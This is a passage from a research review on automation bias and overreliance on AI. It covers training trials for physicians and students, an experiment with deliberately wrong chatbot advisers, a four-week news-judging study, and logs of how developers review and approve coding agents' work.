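The earlier trial has the same limitation. According to its abstract, the results underline the need for AI education. But the groups with and without the language model had both received the training, so the trial measured the benefit of having the model, not of learning about it.

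The team at Lahore University of Management Sciences has since designed a trial that adds help while physicians are making decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a plan to recruit about 50 physicians, each with at least 10 hours of training. All would see six suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which would contain errors. Half would also see the model's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal beside each suggestion.

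Three language models would each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and these ratings would determine the colour. It would be red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average was above that but below 100 percent, and green if all three models were completely confident.

This plan assumes that doctors will still need help after training. The signal would give them a reason to doubt a particular suggestion, which general training can't do. It would also shift part of the judgement from the doctor to the three models, so if all three missed an error, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Because every participant is trained, the design can show whether the cues improve on training alone, but not whether they would work equally well without it.

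### What the courses teach

Course designers can teach people how AI works, how to write better prompts or how to catch errors. Most of the courses mix these, and they differ in how much practice they include:

| Training | Content | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room practice (Bahner and colleagues) | Finding faults by hand, then using an aid that fails | A warning alone | Errors caught the same day |
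| French workshop | Explanation, prompting and judging answers | No workshop | Handling of weak prompts after two days |
| Pakistani physicians' course | Capabilities, prompting and evaluating output | No untrained group | Scores with planted errors |

Better prompting can reduce the number of errors people accept without making them better at noticing errors. Suppose a doctor asks 100 questions, gets 10 wrong answers and accepts half of those. If clearer prompts cut the wrong answers to 6, the doctor accepts 3 errors instead of 5, but overreliance is still 50 percent. Better prompting helps, but it doesn't protect people when a good prompt produces a wrong answer, as the physicians with altered suggestions experienced.

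A course can give people practice without providing evidence that the practice works. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then worked on a diagnostic case. They ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

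So about 3 in 10 of the changes were for the worse. Students whose accuracy changed, whether it rose or fell, rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. Every student heard the lecture, so nobody knows whether the chatbot would have misled more of them without it. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion after the case, which would at least tell students when the chatbot had misled them.

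Evaluations of other courses rely on participants' own assessments. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which doctors in the first three years of American-style specialist training prompted a language model about a fictional patient, compared the outputs and learned a framework for appraising them. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60.4 to 79.5 percent.

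Fifty-three residents answered the survey before the workshop and 44 answered it afterwards. The number who felt confident rose only from 32 to 35. If the nine missing residents had all been unconfident, the confident share would have risen to 73 percent without anyone changing their mind. The residents also became more worried about inaccurate output, which seems a healthy sign, but the survey did not test whether they could spot it.

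Practice at catching errors also depends on good teaching material. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods of describing a model's weaknesses, scoring how well the descriptions matched known weaknesses, with 5 meaning a perfect match. A simple method, showing a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored close to 4 in several tests. The method they used for the lesson in their own user study never scored above 3.25, and they found that descriptions scoring 3 often left out key details.

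Participants became worse at predicting the model's failures on some subjects, perhaps partly because the descriptions were incomplete. Overall, people without graduate-level computer science training improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it, so a lesson on specific failures may help people with less technical knowledge most.

### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigns people to a substantial AI course or no course, then tests them on planted errors some weeks later. Puppart and Aru's trial had random assignment, an untrained group and planted errors, but its lesson lasted four minutes and the test followed immediately. The French study had a longer course and a short delay but no planted errors. The Pakistani trial had a long course and planted errors but no untrained doctors. West Point's cadets differed from the civilians in much besides their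 training.

A convincing trial would mix wrong answers with a larger number of right ones and report how many of each people accepted. The comparison group would use the AI for the same number of hours, without lessons on its errors. A third group could receive explanations but no practice, to show whether practice adds anything. People who practise on mostly wrong examples may learn to reject everything, so the practice should include plenty of right answers.

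Such a trial is feasible. By the earlier estimate, a trial like Puppart and Aru's would need about 60 pupils in each group. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the test, as in France, researchers would have to start with about 80 per group, or more if they assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils.

The delay before testing matters because people keep using AI after a course ends. In the earlier calculation, a lesson stopped affecting a user's checking after 50 answers that all seemed right. Someone who asks a chatbot 10 questions a day would reach that point in five days, so the lesson would still be working in a test given after two days.

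## What repeated use does to checking

Everyday use may shape people's habits more than teaching does, because most people never take a course on AI, and those who do keep using it long after the course ends. Frequent users may check less than occasional users. This could be because experience has taught them which outputs need a check, so less checking alone doesn't show that use made them careless or that they have failed to learn.

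These possibilities require different evidence. A survey can show whether frequent users check less, but researchers have to control people's experience or follow the same people over time to find out whether use changed them. They can tell whether people check in the right places only if they know which outputs were wrong.

### Surveys and the direction of cause

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more.

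It is tempting to conclude that people come to trust AI by using it and then stop thinking. But people who already trust AI probably choose to use it more. Suppose that 100 trusting workers check 30 percent of an AI's outputs, that 100 wary workers check 60 percent, and that using AI never changes anyone's habits. If 70 of the trusting workers and 30 of the wary ones use AI every day, a survey would find this:

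| | Trusting workers | Wary workers | Average share of outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 70 | 30 | 39% |
| Occasional users | 30 | 70 | 51% |

Daily users check 12 points less than occasional users, even though use has had no effect on anybody.

Self-reports can also misrepresent how much people check. Someone who checks 20 of 200 answers a month may say they check "often", while someone who checks 5 of 10 may say "occasionally", even though the first person checks a tenth of the answers and the second checks half. People may also forget quick checks, or exaggerate how often they check because they know they should. In the survey of knowledge workers, someone who had got good results from the AI could have reported the same experience twice, as confidence in the AI and as a task that needed little thought.

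Workload could also link heavy use to less checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and change code with little step-by-step direction. Those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. Heavy users have more to supervise, so they might check less because they run out of attention, even if they trust the AI no more than others do. Causation could run the other way here too, since code is more tiring to supervise when you don't understand it.

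### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned how good each participant's assistant would be, which avoided the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to use AI. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, usually a language model. They could change each answer after discussing it.

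The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would follow it less then if it had misled them in the first four.

In some experiments, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and in others they learned nothing. These are the shares who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

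| Experiment | People advised by a model in conversation | Told the right answers? | Model had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed a bad model less than a good one. Without it, they followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four about as often as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 38 and 48 percent in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.)

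Experiment 3 is the most useful for this report because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times. Its fifth question was also the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong on it and every switch was overreliance. In the other experiments, the model's last answer was right about half the time, so their rates combine responses to good and bad advice.

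Among people whose model had always been right, 67 percent of those who had received feedback accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. Feedback seems to have made this group less careful because they had learned from it that the model was reliable.

They had good reason to trust it, though. Each participant had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and the other two incorrectly. From the feedback, they learned that the model had been right all four times and they had been right only twice. Deferring to the model was therefore a reasonable strategy, even though it failed on the next question and counts as over-reliance when judged by outcome.

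In Experiment 1, people whose model had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent still took its advice on the final question. That question was the one they had felt least sure about, either among those they had got right or among those they had got wrong. In all four experiments, people were easier to persuade when they were less confident.

#### Noticing errors without losing trust

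When the model disagreed with participants in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback accepted 81 percent of its right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones. But people who had resisted a wrong answer did not then treat the model as unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

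This is a weaker kind of learning than the counting rule described earlier, in which every error a user notices raises their estimate of the error rate. A user may suspect an error, reject that answer and trust the next one as much as before.

The experiments also suggest that trust does not have to build up slowly. In Experiment 4, people switched to the model's answer in 83 percent of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had a track record. Human advisers with the same instructions persuaded only 50 percent of people in first conversations. People's trust in the model may have come from using other chatbots, or from the quality of its arguments.

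Across the first three experiments, people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability did better on the original questions in those fields but were not detectably harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Expertise, like AI literacy, was self-rated, and a test might have given a different result.

The experiments involved five conversations in one session, which is not much like months of use. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, so the experiments measured trust in the model's arguments rather than willingness to check them. Only students took part without feedback. A model instructed to mislead is also an extreme case, although that makes the result without feedback more striking, since a model that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to recognise.

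### Why everyday use gives so little feedback

Most everyday use is closer to the experiments without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes its mistakes hard for them to spot. Someone who asks for the date of a medieval treaty, for example, is unlikely to ever find out that the answer was wrong.

When feedback does arrive, it may come too late or have several possible causes. A person who follows a chatbot's advice on pensions may not see the result for 20 years. A job applicant who sends an AI-written letter and hears nothing back can't tell whether the letter was bad, the other applicants were strong or the employer had already chosen someone. Personal or political questions may never have a definite answer.

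Some work gives quick feedback, as when code crashes, but only about visible faults, and code that calculates the wrong tax can still run without an error.

Interviews with experienced users suggest that people change their habits when they learn of an error. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, an AI interviewer asked 129 people how they check the output of Claude, the company's chatbot. Most of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily and had done so for at least six months. About half of the interviewees described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person.

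Eighteen people gave a substantial account of an error they had missed at first, and half of them said the error had changed how they work. Some now require Claude to quote its source before making a recommendation, or review a long task at each step instead of only at the end. These changes are more useful than a general resolution to be careful because they are specific.

This finding comes from only nine people, all of whom had signed up for a course on using AI well. People also remember dramatic failures better than dull ones. The interviewees most often named lack of subject knowledge, not lack of time, as the obstacle to judging Claude's work, and using Claude more would not by itself remove that obstacle.

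### Four weeks of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 adults over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, first alone and then again after discussing them with a chatbot. They then judged new items without help.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
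|---|---|
| Same items, after discussing them with the chatbot | +21.3 points on average |
| New items judged after using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged before using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

The first two figures are percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. The 15-point fall is relative to people's judgments of new items at the end of their first session, when they had already used the chatbot once. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes it as a decline from before the study started.

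The study had no group that did the same task for four weeks without a chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People may have become bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. The study is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused the fall.

#### Losing the skill or losing the habit

If using AI did make people worse at this task, they could have lost either the ability to spot a fake or the habit of looking for one. For example, a translator might have stopped comparing AI translations with the original. If they still know the language well, a reminder or a bonus for finding mistakes could get them checking again, but if their grasp of the language has faded, they need practice.

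In the news study, accuracy at the start of sessions fell less than half as much as accuracy at the end, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. A loss of skill should have shown up at both points in the later sessions. Rani and colleagues take the difference as a sign of short-term dependence or tiredness after using the chatbot, with some recovery between sessions.

That is a reasonable reading, but the two falls are not clearly different. Each has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so if their errors are unrelated, the 8.5-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 12 points. The data are therefore compatible with an equal fall at both times, which would look more like a loss of skill. Paying people for right answers in the last session would have been a better test, because money could restore effort but not a lost skill.

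Accuracy on the new items fell almost entirely because accuracy on fakes dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People were believing more false items without believing more true ones, so they had become worse at telling real news from fake. If they had simply become more inclined to believe everything, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

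These results don't directly measure overreliance on the chatbot. The researchers had already removed the six items their system misjudged, so it should have been right about nearly all the rest, and accepting its verdicts was reasonable. The risk would come later, when someone who can no longer recognise a fake relies on a chatbot that also misses it.

#### People who became passive

Rani and colleagues also read what participants wrote about their thinking at the beginning and end of the study. They classified 14 of the 67 as "Dependency Developers", who had moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. One wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories for them, so they had been "fairly passive in this process".

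The categories are not very firm. The paper also uses the same participant, and the same remark about being passive, to illustrate its "Growing Skeptics", the eight people who became more critical of the chatbot. Admitting to passivity could therefore be a sign of growing acceptance or growing skepticism. Another 15 people said throughout that they relied mainly on their own judgement, so drifting into acceptance was far from universal.

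In the conversations themselves, the share of participants' messages containing phrases of agreement, such as "that makes sense", rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent. The share questioning the chatbot also rose, from 12.8 percent in the first session to 17.7 percent in the second, and was 15.6 percent in the last. Participants may have agreed more only because they had noticed that the chatbot was usually right.

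### Students who were new to ChatGPT

Inexperienced users make both kinds of error too. For *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues gave students at a private American university half an hour to work with ChatGPT on quiz problems in subjects including mathematics, physics, chemistry and economics. This was in autumn 2023, and few of the students knew the tool well. The researchers analysed 315 conversations by 182 students, using another language model to label whether ChatGPT's replies were correct and relevant and whether the student had followed them.

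Counting up the published categories gives this:

| ChatGPT's advice | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant (212 conversations) | 131 (62%) | 81 (38%) |
| Wrong (56 conversations) | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |

In the remaining 47 conversations, the replies were correct but did not address what the student needed, often because the student had not given ChatGPT the problem.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on AI. Students ignored good advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, and followed wrong advice and got it wrong in only 13. But ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice. The underreliance rate was 38 percent, while the overreliance rate was 54 percent. Students followed good advice only 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, with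 a margin of error of about 15 points, so they may not have been telling the two apart at all.

The figure for wrong advice is uncertain, because students still got the problem right in 17 of the 30 conversations in which they followed it. Some of those replies may have contained a slip that didn't affect the answer, or the labelling model, which agreed with human labels a little over 85 percent of the time, may have been mistaken.

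Half of the 131 students' attempts that followed good advice still ended in a wrong answer. In one example, ChatGPT correctly gave the formula for entropy as heat divided by temperature, but the student entered 20, apparently the temperature in Celsius, instead of 293 kelvin. A researcher who looked only at the final answer might have concluded that the student had rejected the AI's advice.

Half an hour was too short to show the effects of long familiarity, and 87 of the students consulted ChatGPT on only one problem. Among those who consulted it on more, the most common sequences show no clear improvement. Three students followed good advice to a right answer on two problems in a row, while four did so once and then followed good advice to a wrong answer. These numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that a good first experience taught students how to use the next reply.

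### Experienced users in the logs

Usage logs record what people do over months of real work. The most relevant ones come from software development, where people review and approve what an AI has written.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that coding agents had submitted to public projects. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests during about seven months of 2025. The share approved rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

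Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals of AI changes is habituation, in which reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes begin to approve them by reflex. They argue that reviewers whose trust had risen for good reason would have approved more but inspected just as closely. Instead, the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −.56). General leniency doesn't explain the rise, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The AI's changes also did not get smaller.

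That argument is not convincing. Reviewers comment largely to point out problems, so code with fewer problems would get fewer comments however closely reviewers read it. And if the code had improved, inspecting it less would have been sensible. The developers of all four main agents updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

A small improvement would be enough to explain the main result. Suppose that reviewers always approve 90 percent of good changes and 10 percent of bad ones. Then:

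approval rate = 0.9 × share of good changes + 0.1 × share of bad changes

If 25 percent of the changes are good, reviewers approve 30 percent of all changes. If 33.5 percent are good, they approve 36.8 percent. The whole rise could therefore occur with no change in anyone's judgement. The number of bugs later found in approved changes would be a better measure. If that number rose along with approvals, habituation would be the better explanation.

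The typical gap between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that gap is probably waiting, and the logs don't record how long anyone spent reading, so the increase doesn't show whether people checked more or less carefully.

#### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it take every action without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's logs. Experience leads many people to hand over more control, but whether that means they check less depends on what counts as checking.

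Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's analysis, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around 10 sessions interrupt it in 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in around 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

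If that is right, use may teach people to check more selectively. But users can step in at the right moment only if they notice that something is wrong, and the logs don't show how many errors they missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which the agent fails more often. Part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a default setting they found annoying. The people who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the problem of who chooses to use AI applies here too.

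In the sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), users of coding agents interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. But an objection shows only that the user noticed one fault, and they may have accepted others in the same code.

Logs also miss checks made outside the conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced an output such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. A polished product may have discouraged them from looking for faults. But they may also have run the app or shown the document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the log.

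### When checking less is justified

Models have improved a great deal, so some decline in checking is what sensible users ought to show. How much is justified depends on the errors that get through. If a check always finds an error, then:

errors that get through = error rate × share of outputs not checked

Suppose a user checks 80 percent of outputs from a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Two errors in every 100 outputs get through. If a new model is wrong only 5 percent of the time and the user halves their checking to 40 percent because errors have halved, three get through. Checking 60 percent would have kept the number at two.

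The time saved may still justify the extra error. A log that recorded only the fall in checking, from 80 to 40 percent, would make the user look far more careless than they are, and one that recorded only the model's improvement would leave out the extra error.

Users also need some way of knowing that the model has improved. A programmer whose tests now fail less often has evidence for checking less. Someone who asks a chatbot about history or diet usually has no such evidence but may reduce their checking just as much. If they check less as models get better, they would probably have done so even without the improvement.
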